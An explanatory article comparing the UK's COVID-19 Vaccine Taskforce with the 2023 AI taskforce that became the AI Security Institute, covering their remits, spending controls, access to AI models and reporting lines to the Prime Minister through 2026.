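# The Vaccine Taskforce as a model for Britain's 2023 AI taskforce

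## The two taskforces in outline

The Vaccine Taskforce was a British government unit that secured COVID-19 vaccines for the United Kingdom. It ran from April 2020 to September 2022, and Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, chaired it for most of 2020. In April 2023, the government announced £100 million for a new taskforce on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and presented the Vaccine Taskforce as its model. The AI taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Its researchers test leading AI models for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before the companies release them.

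Both taskforces were teams inside government departments, not regulators or free-standing agencies. Their founders wanted them to avoid some of those departments' usual ways of working.

### How a department normally works

A minister, usually a Secretary of State in the cabinet, heads each department, decides its policy and answers to Parliament for it. Permanent officials work under the ministers and stay when the government changes. The most senior official, the permanent secretary, is normally also the accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. This gives the official some leverage over the minister, because an accounting officer who thinks a proposal is improper or poor value must object, and may then go ahead only on the minister's written instruction.

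The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, had the final say on large spending by both taskforces. It lets each department commit money without asking up to a set amount, called the delegated spending limit. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes the standard procedure at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which housed the Vaccine Taskforce. A director general, one rank below the permanent secretary, could approve an investment of up to £20 million. Anything larger went to the department's Projects and Investments Committee, which typically took four weeks and made a recommendation to the accounting officer and the relevant ministers. The Treasury also had to approve anything above £70 million, and anything novel or contentious at any price. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other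 departments, separately approved commercial deals above £10 million. An advance order worth hundreds of millions of pounds, for a vaccine that might never work, would be subject to all these checks.

Each civil service post has a grade with a set pay band, and managers normally fill vacancies by open competition. This system suits generalists, who build a career by moving from post to post, but works less well for hiring people with scarce skills. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham criticised the "rotating seats" of the central civil service. She also criticised its default of bringing in management consultants, because officials don't acquire expertise if they always outsource it.

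With AI, the difficulty is largely pay. A speaker at a conference for AI engineers put the pay gap for digital specialists in government at 35%, according to notes from AI Engineer (2026). The gap is far wider for leading researchers. The Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

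### What "taskforce" and "startup inside government" mean

A taskforce has no legal existence apart from the department that houses it, so ministers can create or close one simply by announcing it. It usually brings together officials and outside experts to do one urgent job that cuts across several departments. Such a unit is not expected to outlast its job, and Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called the pandemic versions "temporary taskforces" in the inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*.

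A taskforce differs from its host department only to the extent that others grant it exceptions. The Prime Minister can give it his attention, for example, and the Treasury can raise its spending limit. So when a government says it has modelled one taskforce on another, it is useful to check which of the first taskforce's exceptions the second also received.

The startup comparison is the looser of the two, and it predates the AI taskforce by a decade. The Government Digital Service (GDS), a Cabinet Office unit founded in 2011 to rebuild the government's websites, also presented itself as a startup. *Whitehall's revenge*, an article in The Long and Short, recalls that GDS told recruits "you're not joining the civil service, you're joining GDS". It argues that this attitude attracted real digital talent and also fed a good deal of hubris.

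The AI taskforce took up the phrase in the opening line of its first progress report, published on 7 September 2023 and written in the voice of its chair, Ian Hogarth: "The Taskforce is a start-up inside government" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* highlighted the phrase at once. The taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, kept the idea. In a post introducing its first published test results, it described its work as realising "this vision of a startup inside the government". A later page about its organisation explained the idea as combining the authority of government with the expertise and agility of the private sector.

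In the last paragraph of its 2023 progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce conceded that "it plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Its accounting officer was the permanent secretary of its host department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its spending was subject to the same Treasury controls as any other departmental spending, and its appointments to the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Unlike a real startup, a unit of DSIT could not offer its staff shares, spend its funding more or less as it liked, or go bankrupt. On the taskforce's own account, then, "startup" described who worked there and how fast they moved, not the financial rules they worked under.

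### The Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 to 2022

A UK government news story about the Vaccine Taskforce's leadership dates its start to March 2020, but the government's official history, *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, puts its creation in early April. Alok Sharma, the Business Secretary, announced the taskforce on 17 April 2020, with Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, and Jonathan Van-Tam, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer, leading it. Its first members were to include the drug company AstraZeneca and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity, according to the announcement in WiredGov's *Government launches Vaccine Taskforce to combat coronavirus* (2020).

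This first version lasted only a few weeks. Its core was a small team of BEIS civil servants. In her written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham said they knew little about the pharmaceutical industry and had no close relationships with vaccine companies. Vallance tried to fill the gap with an advisory board of outside experts, who met the officials by video call every two weeks. Bingham had an interest in describing the arrangement she replaced as inadequate, but the National Audit Office also recorded the government's concern that the civil service lacked the knowledge to secure vaccines quickly.

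Bingham formally took over on 6 May 2020, after setting conditions for accepting the job. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the taskforce "was relaunched with a steering group", correcting counsel's suggestion that the officials and outside experts had merged into one body. She chose the group's industry experts herself, and they sat alongside civil servants newly brought in for particular skills. The advisory board continued alongside the group for a while, and the BEIS team "was rebuilt". Later governments had this second version in mind, with an outside chair who reported to the Prime Minister, when they invoked the Vaccine Taskforce.

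By 8 December 2020 the government had signed contracts for five vaccines, each before the medicines regulator had approved it. The suppliers were AstraZeneca (with the University of Oxford), Valneva, Pfizer (with BioNTech), Novavax and Moderna. A higher figure of seven, which also circulates, comes from a press release of the same day, the UK government's *Government's Vaccines Taskforce has worked "decisively" and at "great pace"* (2020), which included two deals that were not yet binding contracts. The regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and vaccination began on 8 December, less than eight months after the taskforce's launch. Developing a vaccine and getting it to the public usually takes at least ten years, according to the National Audit Office. The taskforce was responsible for supply, while the health department and the National Health Service ran the vaccination campaign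 in England.

Bingham left that month, as she had agreed when she took the job, and her deputy Clive Dix stood in until Richard Sykes, a former head of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, became chair. On 1 March 2021 the UK government announced in *Update on the Vaccine Taskforce* (2021) that BEIS would share responsibility for the taskforce with the health department, and the taskforce became a joint unit that August. It closed in September 2022. The UK Health Security Agency, a public health body, took over vaccine supply as a permanent function, and the Office for Life Sciences took over the programme for manufacturing vaccines in Britain.

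### The AI taskforce and its successors, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak's government first mentioned an AI taskforce in March 2023, in a review of foreign and security policy. The details followed on 24 April in a government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The new body would be called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that are trained on huge amounts of data and can be used for many different tasks. The government described the taskforce as "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce" and called the £100 million "initial start-up funding". It said the taskforce would have an expert chair, who had not yet been appointed, and would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

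The UK government named Ian Hogarth as chair of the AI taskforce on 18 June 2023. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and had co-written an annual survey of AI research and industry since 2018. In the release announcing his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers repeated the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce and made it more specific. They said the AI taskforce would be "operating with the same agility and delegated authority", so that the chair and his team could "make decisions at pace".

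The April release likened the taskforce to something successful, a claim that is hard to dispute and hard to test. The June release made a claim about powers, saying that the taskforce had delegated authority. In British government, that term has a fairly exact meaning. It means that someone more senior has handed down the right to take certain decisions without coming back for approval. Neither release specified who had handed down which decisions. The progress report, published twelve weeks later, gave an assurance that the taskforce was subject to the same Treasury controls as everyone else. The two statements are compatible if the delegated authority covered hiring and research but not money, though most readers would have taken the June release to promise more than that.

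The body then changed its name three times in under eighteen months. On 7 September 2023, the day of the progress report, it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, frontier AI being the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the taskforce would become "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem", with Hogarth still as chair. The Institute kept the research and testing of AI models, while the department kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. On 14 February 2025 the Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, according to a note at the top of *Our First Year*, a review by its then leaders, Ilott and Leung.

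In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, broke up DSIT, the Institute's parent department, and divided its work among other departments. Dunlop criticised the decision in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. On 22 July the UK government said in *Machinery of Government changes* that the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, in *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it gave the destination as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), a new central department that includes Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office.

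The second of those announcements also introduced another AI Taskforce, easily confused with the 2023 one. The 2026 AI Taskforce is separate from the Institute and handles the government's AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Its chair is Vallance, now Lord Vallance. The UK government again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model to learn from and described Vallance as best known for leading that taskforce, without mentioning that Bingham had chaired it from its relaunch in May 2020.

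British ministers have therefore turned to the Vaccine Taskforce as a model twice in just over three years, for two AI bodies with quite different jobs. They borrowed, or hoped to borrow, six parts of its design: the task, the reporting line to the Prime Minister, the chair from outside government, the money and the speed of approving it, the hiring of specialists, and the lifespan.

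## What each taskforce was asked to do, and with what leverage

An organisation built to buy vaccines may not suit people who test AI models. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, gave the Vaccine Taskforce three goals, listed in the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020 Achievements and Future Strategy* (2020): secure promising vaccines for the British population as quickly as possible, arrange for vaccines to be distributed internationally, and establish a long-term vaccine strategy to prepare the country for future pandemics.

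The first goal took priority, and Bingham defended it early. Bingham (2024) says in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* that Johnson told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would "have a British flag on it". She replied that her job was to find a safe and effective one, wherever it came from. In June 2020 she circulated seven goals for the end of the year, each with a page of measurable targets. The first was to obtain rights to a diverse range of vaccines that could protect the high-priority groups by the first half of 2021. The health department put those groups at 30 million people, and most of the vaccines needed two doses, so the taskforce had to find about 60 million effective doses within a year.

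An outside expert who advised the Vaccine Taskforce before Bingham and Dix arrived told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the taskforce had risked becoming "a talking shop" and had lacked the clear mission it soon developed.

The other two goals received much less money. By December 2020 the government had committed up to £619 million to global efforts, most of it from the aid budget, and £302 million to manufacturing in Britain, according to the National Audit Office. The goals could also conflict. In early 2021 Dix, then interim chair, objected when the government bought tens of millions of doses from India. He thought the purchase undermined the second goal, and that Britain no longer needed the doses because it had already vaccinated its most vulnerable people.

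### Why buy vaccines that may fail

In April 2020 officials at BEIS counted about 190 COVID-19 vaccines in development around the world. They discarded every candidate that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. They cut the list to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver what it promised. Twelve of these went through due diligence first, with experts examining the trial data and the plans for manufacturing at scale. BEIS opened commercial negotiations with six companies.

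The National Audit Office found that the reviewers had not used a common scoring system, which made it harder to compare how they had chosen each vaccine. Officials replied that ministers were making decisions as information came in and could not have compared different types of vaccine side by side.

The five contracts signed by 8 December 2020 covered 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. AstraZeneca was to supply 100 million, Valneva and Novavax 60 million each, Pfizer 40 million and Moderna 7 million. The government agreed to pay £914 million of this upfront, before the regulator had approved anything. If a vaccine won approval, the payment would count towards the purchase. If it failed, the government could recover the full payment under only one contract, part of it under two others, and none under the remaining two.

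Paying for unproven vaccines made sense because any one of them was unlikely to work. In April 2020 vaccine experts told Bingham that a candidate in clinical trials had about a 15% chance of proving effective, and one still in the laboratory 10% or less. If each candidate succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 15% each, five vaccines give a 56% chance of at least one success, and twelve give 86%. BEIS at first planned to buy up to twelve.

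The formula assumes that each vaccine's chance of success is independent of the others'. Twelve vaccines built on the same technique might all fail for the same reason, and then the last eleven would add almost nothing, so the taskforce bought several types. *First Witness Statement of Clive James Dix PhD* (Dix, 2024) describes a diverse portfolio, chosen so that the candidates did not all share the same risks of failure. Some used messenger RNA, which carries genetic instructions for making a viral protein, and others used a harmless virus to deliver such instructions. Both types were quick to develop, but by Bingham's account no regulator had approved a vaccine of either kind when she took over in May 2020. Older methods, based on proteins or whole viruses, had a long record but took more time. Bingham used the same portfolio approach when investing in biotechnology companies.

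This insurance meant ordering surplus doses. The government ordered more than four times the 60 million doses that the priority groups needed, and the AstraZeneca order alone would have covered them. Still, the £914 million paid upfront was about a twelfth of £11 billion, BEIS's lowest estimate of the programme's economic benefit. Its highest estimate was £231 billion, and neither figure included the wider health and social benefits. Bingham dismissed the department's calculations as speculation, but the case for buying early did not depend on a precise estimate. The upfront money also paid for trials and manufacturing before approval, so that doses would be ready when approval came.

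The regulator eventually approved all seven of the vaccines the taskforce selected, including the two without binding contracts in December 2020. If each had had a 15% chance of success, as the experts estimated, and the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all seven succeeding would have been less than one in 500,000. The experts must have been too pessimistic, at least about the vaccines the taskforce chose. Good selection probably explains part of the result. Dix and his team advised the government to stop funding a vaccine from Imperial College London, whose trials later failed. He also says he came under considerable pressure to endorse a non-refundable contract with Moderna, worth several hundred million pounds, for delivery in September 2020. His review found that Moderna was unlikely to deliver before the following spring. The government settled for a much smaller order, which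 arrived late.

### A small customer with something to offer

The taskforce chose to buy vaccines alone, although Britain, with 30 million people to vaccinate, was a small customer beside the United States, Japan and the European Union. France had proposed pooling its efforts with Britain and Germany, and the three countries together had more than 200 million people. The European Commission later set up a scheme for the whole EU. Bingham saw the attraction of greater bargaining power, but under the EU scheme Britain would have had no say in which vaccines to buy and would have had to abandon its own negotiations, including those with AstraZeneca.

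The Vaccine Taskforce then tried to make Britain the best client a vaccine company could have. According to Dix, it could offer support with clinical trials, a registry of volunteers, laboratory testing of samples, and factories to make vaccines and put them into vials. Smaller companies could also get money to expand production. The National Audit Office reported that all five contracts also gave the company some protection against legal claims over side effects, and that four of them set no cap on what the government might pay.

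The Vaccine Taskforce could offer companies money, practical help and legal protection, with a contract setting out what it would get in return. A company that turned down the offer would lose a sale.

### The AI remit shrinks

The AI taskforce also began with three jobs, set out in April 2023 in the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Ministers asked it to build up Britain's own "sovereign" capability in foundation models, spread their use through public services and the wider economy, and make them safe and reliable. They intended to invest the £100 million in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. Under that plan, the taskforce would have been a buyer, and the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce would have been fairly close.

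The plan changed within weeks, when the UK government appointed Hogarth in June and made safety research a key focus for the months before the Bletchley Park summit. By September, Hogarth was describing the mission set by the Prime Minister as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" (Frontier AI Taskforce). The taskforce kept its other two jobs. BusinessCloud reported that it would build up its capability for them in the coming months, and on 19 September ministers still listed all three jobs in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

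Between those two announcements, Hogarth explained his priorities to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was investigating large language models, the foundation models trained mainly on text (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said the core objective was "state capacity", meaning that the government should employ people able to judge the technology for themselves. Baroness Harding, who had run England's COVID-19 test-and-trace service, asked whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities. "No, not at all," he replied. "It is a sequencing challenge." Researchers had begun to warn that AI might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. His experience of startups had taught him that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing", so he wanted to deal with those dangers first.

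The taskforce never reached the later steps in the sequence. When it became the Institute that November, it kept only the safety work, and the other two jobs stayed with DSIT. No taskforce was responsible for the use of AI in public services again until the 2026 AI Taskforce, more than two and a half years later.

A good argument for the narrower mission was that people whose job is to promote a company's products in schools and hospitals are badly placed to publish damaging test results about them. But public-service procurement was the part of the April plan that would have given the taskforce something to buy. By June, when ministers repeated the vaccine comparison in stronger terms, they were already moving the taskforce towards work that would depend mainly on companies' voluntary cooperation.

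### Access by consent

Researchers can test a model before its release only if the company gives them access. In the UK Government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. This could mean anything from an ordinary account a few days early to permission to examine a model's inner workings. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

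Later descriptions of the companies' promise of access were warmer but not much more definite. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce called it "deep model access". When Sunak opened the Institute in November, the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that leading AI companies had agreed to partner with it. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) described the details of early access as "light". The companies had made their original pledge to the taskforce, and DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for the Institute. DSIT also said that the Institute would not declare any model safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. The Institute had no legal power to make a company give it access.

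In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the AI Security Institute before releasing them, and that only Google DeepMind had. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public model, without giving the Institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Some people close to the matter privately disputed Politico's account, and the secrecy around unreleased models made the dispute hard to settle. But the first test results the Institute published, that May, came from models already available to the public. The Institute has since tested some models before release, so voluntary access can work, but the companies decided when it began.

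Britain's small size also mattered. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies could not meet separate demands in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American AI safety institute. The Vaccine Taskforce had faced a similar problem and responded by offering contracts and practical help. The AI taskforce had little money to offer such large companies. Its entire £100 million was about a third of what BEIS had expected to spend on one vaccine, and Hogarth told the Lords committee that investors had put $20 billion into companies trying to build super-intelligent AI.

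The Institute could offer companies some help that money could not easily buy. DSIT argued that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because the work required very sensitive knowledge. A company testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, may not have staff cleared to know which steps are dangerous. DSIT also suggested that the Institute could pass information between companies that competition law and commercial secrecy discouraged from talking directly. Like the trial support and volunteer registry of 2020, these offers gave companies a practical reason to cooperate. They provided less leverage than vaccine purchases had, because an AI company could launch its product without them, while a vaccine company needed customers for its doses.

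### How well the comparison fits

The comparison is strongest on expertise, because in both cases most of the people who understood the technology worked outside government. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had paused his doctorate to take the job. BEIS had been similarly short of vaccine expertise in spring 2020. Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, told the Communications and Digital Committee that most cutting-edge AI work was happening in industrial laboratories, and so "we cannot do what we have always done".

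Innes also argued for urgency by comparing AI with fertility treatment. Twelve years passed between the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, and the law that governed it, which left time for a careful public inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. With AI, Innes said, "we do not have 12 years". The pressure was less stark than in 2020, when people were dying every day, but the summit gave the AI taskforce a fixed date to work towards.

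Both bodies also had to spend before they knew whether the spending would prove necessary, though the AI taskforce had no equivalent to a clinical trial. In 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, but a trial would produce a result, and the regulator would then approve or reject the vaccine. An AI model that passes every test may still do something dangerous that nobody thought to test for, and DSIT accepted that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities or guarantee that its safeguards worked.

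This made success hard to define. The Institute's official mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and it is hard to count surprises that did not happen. Hogarth told the Lords he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw a tangible benefit in daily life. Opinion polls could measure the first, but much of the second depended on work his team had postponed. In its September report, the Frontier AI Taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined experience at the frontier of AI, which had passed 50 years. That was a reasonable measure of recruitment after eleven weeks, but it did not measure results in the way that the number of doses secured did for Bingham's taskforce.

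Other witnesses at the same hearing doubted whether a small central team was the right approach. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that released its models openly, welcomed the taskforce but wanted sustained investment across the whole industry. He argued that most uses of AI would rely on small models that organisations could run and adapt themselves, rather than on frontier models from a few companies around San Francisco. He had a commercial interest in that view, but it was a fair challenge to a taskforce that had started with a mandate to spread AI through the economy. Harding worried that the taskforce was building a team from a single discipline. Its advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she struggled to see how AI researchers alone could design the safeguards. Hogarth pointed to the national security officials and the practising doctor on the board,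 and asked for patience.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had advised the government on AI for years, raised the objection most directly relevant to the model. He said an organisation can place its experts close to everyday operations, as Amazon did when he worked there, or gather them in a separate central group. The central group absorbs new expertise faster but "really struggles to distribute that expertise" to everyone else. He also wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, and was nervous about so much attention going to £100 million when the main public research funder spent about £7 billion a year.

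The Vaccine Taskforce had faced a similar problem. After Bingham reorganised it, Public Health England, the agency that stored and distributed vaccines, complained that people with experience of vaccination campaigns were not always represented on the taskforce's senior boards. The National Audit Office found that the agency and the health service had no regular senior seat on the programme board until September 2020. The damage was limited because the taskforce eventually had to hand over a supply of vaccines, and the health service already knew how to vaccinate people. A central AI team asked to change how schools, hospitals and call centres worked would have had to pass on the expertise itself. Lawrence's objection therefore applies most strongly to the parts of the April remit that the AI taskforce gave up. A separate group of specialists can test models largely by themselves, provided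 the companies give them access.

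## The line to the Prime Minister

The head of a unit inside a British department rarely deals with the Prime Minister. The head answers to a director general, who answers to the permanent secretary, and the Secretary of State seeks any agreement the unit needs from the rest of government. The Prime Minister tends to hear about the unit only when ministers disagree or something goes wrong. Governments promised that the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020, the AI taskforce in 2023 and the 2026 AI Taskforce would report directly to the Prime Minister, but the three arrangements differed.

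### Two lines of accountability in 2020

In 2020 only Bingham, the taskforce's chair, had a direct line to the Prime Minister. She reported to Johnson and was accountable to neither BEIS nor the health department, according to the National Audit Office. The taskforce itself was still part of BEIS. Its senior responsible owner, the official answerable for the programme's delivery, took up the post in June 2020 and reported to the BEIS accounting officer. BEIS answered to Parliament for securing the vaccines. Bingham confirmed this split when counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) described it to her.

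Each line had its own committee. Bingham chaired the steering group, which set the strategy. The senior responsible owner chaired the programme board, which drew its members from several departments and was the main decision-making body. For each vaccine purchase, the steering group made a recommendation, the programme board approved it, and the proposed contract then went through BEIS's spending checks and on to a panel of ministers. Vallance's advisory board acted as a sounding board.

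Bingham had the Prime Minister's backing but no power to commit money. She told the inquiry that her steering group "did not have spending authority" and could only recommend. This arrangement made sense for a chair who had come from outside government for six months. She could set the direction without being personally answerable for billions of pounds, and the officials who would have to defend the spending stayed in the normal chain of accountability.

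It also left some uncertainty about who was responsible for what. Officials did not agree the details of the senior responsible owner's duties until November 2020, five months after the appointment. By then BEIS had signed at least four of its five vaccine contracts.

### What the direct line was for

Bingham took the job on the condition that she report directly to Johnson. She told the inquiry that there were clear tensions between the business and health departments, and that she expected ministers and officials to interfere unless everyone knew she reported to the Prime Minister. She called the decision to have her report to him "worth its weight in gold".

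Her evidence about COVID-19 treatments shows the kind of trouble she had in mind. When she looked into whether the taskforce should take on treatments as well as vaccines, she found "open warfare" between the two departments and probably too many people already involved in the early trials. She left most of that work to others. The taskforce kept only the neutralising antibodies, some of which could protect people whose immune systems do not respond to a vaccine.

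Bingham also insisted that the taskforce sit in BEIS, because its work was commercial: finding manufacturers, assessing them and negotiating contracts. BEIS was one of two feuding departments, and its minister would normally have controlled a taskforce based there. Bingham's line to Johnson let her use BEIS as a base without taking orders from its Secretary of State.

Her catch-ups with Johnson and Number 10 were "not very regular", she said, but she had regular ones with Alok Sharma, the Business Secretary, although she did not formally report to him. She did most of her reporting at the steering group's meetings, held at eight in the morning on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. More and more officials asked to join, and the meetings became the way the rest of government kept up with the taskforce.

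The line to the Prime Minister seems to have worked mainly as a deterrent. Ministers and officials knew that Bingham could go to Johnson if they obstructed her, so she seldom had to. This is an inference from her account alone, and she was defending an arrangement she had demanded. But it fits her statement that, by and large, she got the independence she had asked for.

Johnson also used the line to tell Bingham what he wanted. She recalled that he constantly pressed her to act quickly because people were dying, and that he wanted Britain at the forefront of supplying vaccines to the world. She shared those goals, but not his hope for a successful vaccine with a British flag on it, which she declined to pursue. A chair with less standing, or one who wanted a longer career in government, might have found it harder to refuse him.

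Matt Hancock, then Health Secretary, credited a different reporting line. Hancock (2024), in *Sixth Witness Statement of Matt Hancock*, divided the vaccine programme into scientific research, regulation, buying and manufacture, and deployment, and accepted that each had its own line of accountability. But he said that Van-Tam, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer, drew them together in practice. Van-Tam reported to Hancock, so Hancock, like the other witness, was praising an arrangement he was part of.

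Their accounts do agree that the programme needed protection from political interference. Hancock also recalled being involved in appointing the taskforce's chair and sitting on the board of ministers that formally made the purchasing decisions. So the direct line freed Bingham from the health department's instructions, but the taskforce still needed the Health Secretary's agreement to its largest contracts.

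### The organisations without a seat

The taskforce's independence disadvantaged the organisations that would have to vaccinate people. When BEIS set up the steering group in May 2020, it gave no place to the health department, Public Health England or NHS England, which runs the health service in England. Van-Tam was a member, and Hancock credited him with long experience of deploying vaccines, but he did not represent the bodies that would store and deliver them.

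After Bingham's reorganisation in June, Public Health England complained that operational experience was missing. The health department joined a revised programme board in July, but NHS England did not take its seat until September. NHS England told the National Audit Office that the taskforce had consulted it regularly in the meantime, so it had lacked formal influence more than contact.

Formal influence mattered because the choice of vaccine largely determined how to deliver it. Staff had to store the Pfizer vaccine between −80°C and −60°C. It came in packs of 975 doses, which lasted five days in a refrigerator once thawed, and trained staff had to dilute it before use. Such packs suited a sports stadium much better than a care home, but care home residents were first in line for vaccination.

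The taskforce also depended on Public Health England, which had the licence and qualified staff legally required to buy vaccines. Since BEIS was now the buyer, the agency had to help the taskforce get a licence.

Meanwhile, by August, the health department, NHS England and Public Health England had each set up its own deployment board. That month the BEIS accounting officer wrote to their counterpart at the health department to settle which department was responsible for what, and who would pay for deployment. In September Hancock put one NHS England official in charge of deployment in England. A new board, chaired jointly by that official and BEIS's deployment lead, replaced the others.

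Vaccination began six days after the regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine, so the summer's confusion did not delay the start. The chair's direct line to the Prime Minister was not the only cause of that confusion, since BEIS decided who sat on the early boards. But because she answered to neither department, she had less reason to include the health department's agencies, and the Health Secretary could not simply instruct her to.

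### A shared line, and then a change of Prime Minister

From the beginning, the AI taskforce reported directly to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, who ran its host department. In 2020, Bingham reported directly to Johnson, so she did not have to answer to the minister in charge of the department that hosted the Vaccine Taskforce.

In a serious dispute the difference might not have mattered much, because Sunak could overrule his Technology Secretary. It would have mattered more in an ordinary week, when the Technology Secretary, whose department housed the taskforce, was likely to have more time for its problems. The taskforce's accounting officer was also DSIT's, just as the Vaccine Taskforce's had been BEIS's. The AI taskforce therefore fully copied the Vaccine Taskforce's accountability to a department, but had a weaker version of its line to the Prime Minister.

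The AI taskforce also needed less protection from rival departments. In 2020 two large departments had strong claims on the vaccine programme. DSIT, which the government had created two months before announcing the AI taskforce, was the obvious department to handle AI policy, and no other department had a comparable claim. The security services had an interest in the most dangerous uses of AI, but Hogarth had brought national security officials onto his advisory board.

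The AI taskforce did get Sunak's attention. He announced the companies' promise of early access himself, set the mission that Hogarth described to the public, and brought the summit to Bletchley Park. All of this depended on Sunak's interest in the subject and his decision to take it up personally, rather than on a reporting line.

After the summit, the taskforce became the Institute, a directorate of DSIT. A directorate is a standard division of a British department, led by a director, who ranks below a director general. On an organisation chart, a director general, a permanent secretary and a Secretary of State now stood between the Institute's senior official and Number 10.

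Sunak lost the general election in July 2024 and Keir Starmer replaced him. The Institute kept its place in DSIT and its work on advanced models, but it had lost the Prime Minister who founded it, and nothing obliged his successor to take the same interest. The Vaccine Taskforce never went through such a change. Johnson was Prime Minister for the whole of Bingham's term, and the taskforce closed in September 2022, the month he left office.

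Under Starmer the Technology Secretary spoke for the Institute in Parliament, as the Business Secretary had for the Vaccine Taskforce. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, warned in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misused them. He also promised to keep both Houses informed of the Institute's work. Reporting through a minister was normal for part of a department, and it gave the Institute no special claim on the Prime Minister's time.

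### One adviser with two jobs

In 2025 Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI while keeping her job at the Institute. For test results, this was arguably a better channel than the reporting line Sunak had announced. A Prime Minister may hear little from an organisation that reports to him, but Leung could tell him what the Institute was finding because she helped to run the research.

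But the adviser's job was much wider than testing. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) described work on the public sector, national security and economic growth. In the same announcement, the AI minister thanked her for an AI agreement with Ukraine and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. In 2023 ministers had separated safety work from promoting AI. Leung's two posts combined them again, which gave the safety researchers a voice in growth policy, though one of their leaders now also had a stake in its success.

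Leung did both jobs until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to the 2026 AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office said on 23 September that the Prime Minister would have a new adviser "in due course". It did not say whether that person would also work at the Institute.

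### The July 2026 reorganisation

By the time Leung stepped back, the Institute had a new parent body. Burnham took office in the week of 20 July 2026, promising major reform. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that week that his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities with a sharpening geopolitical environment. AI mattered to both, and Burnham moved responsibility for it to the centre of government almost at once.

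When Burnham broke up DSIT, the OPMC took over the government's overall AI strategy as well as the Institute. The OPMC also included Number 10 North, a second base for the Prime Minister at Heron House in Manchester. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Burnham had publicly called for decentralisation but was now bringing a range of government functions under Number 10's control.

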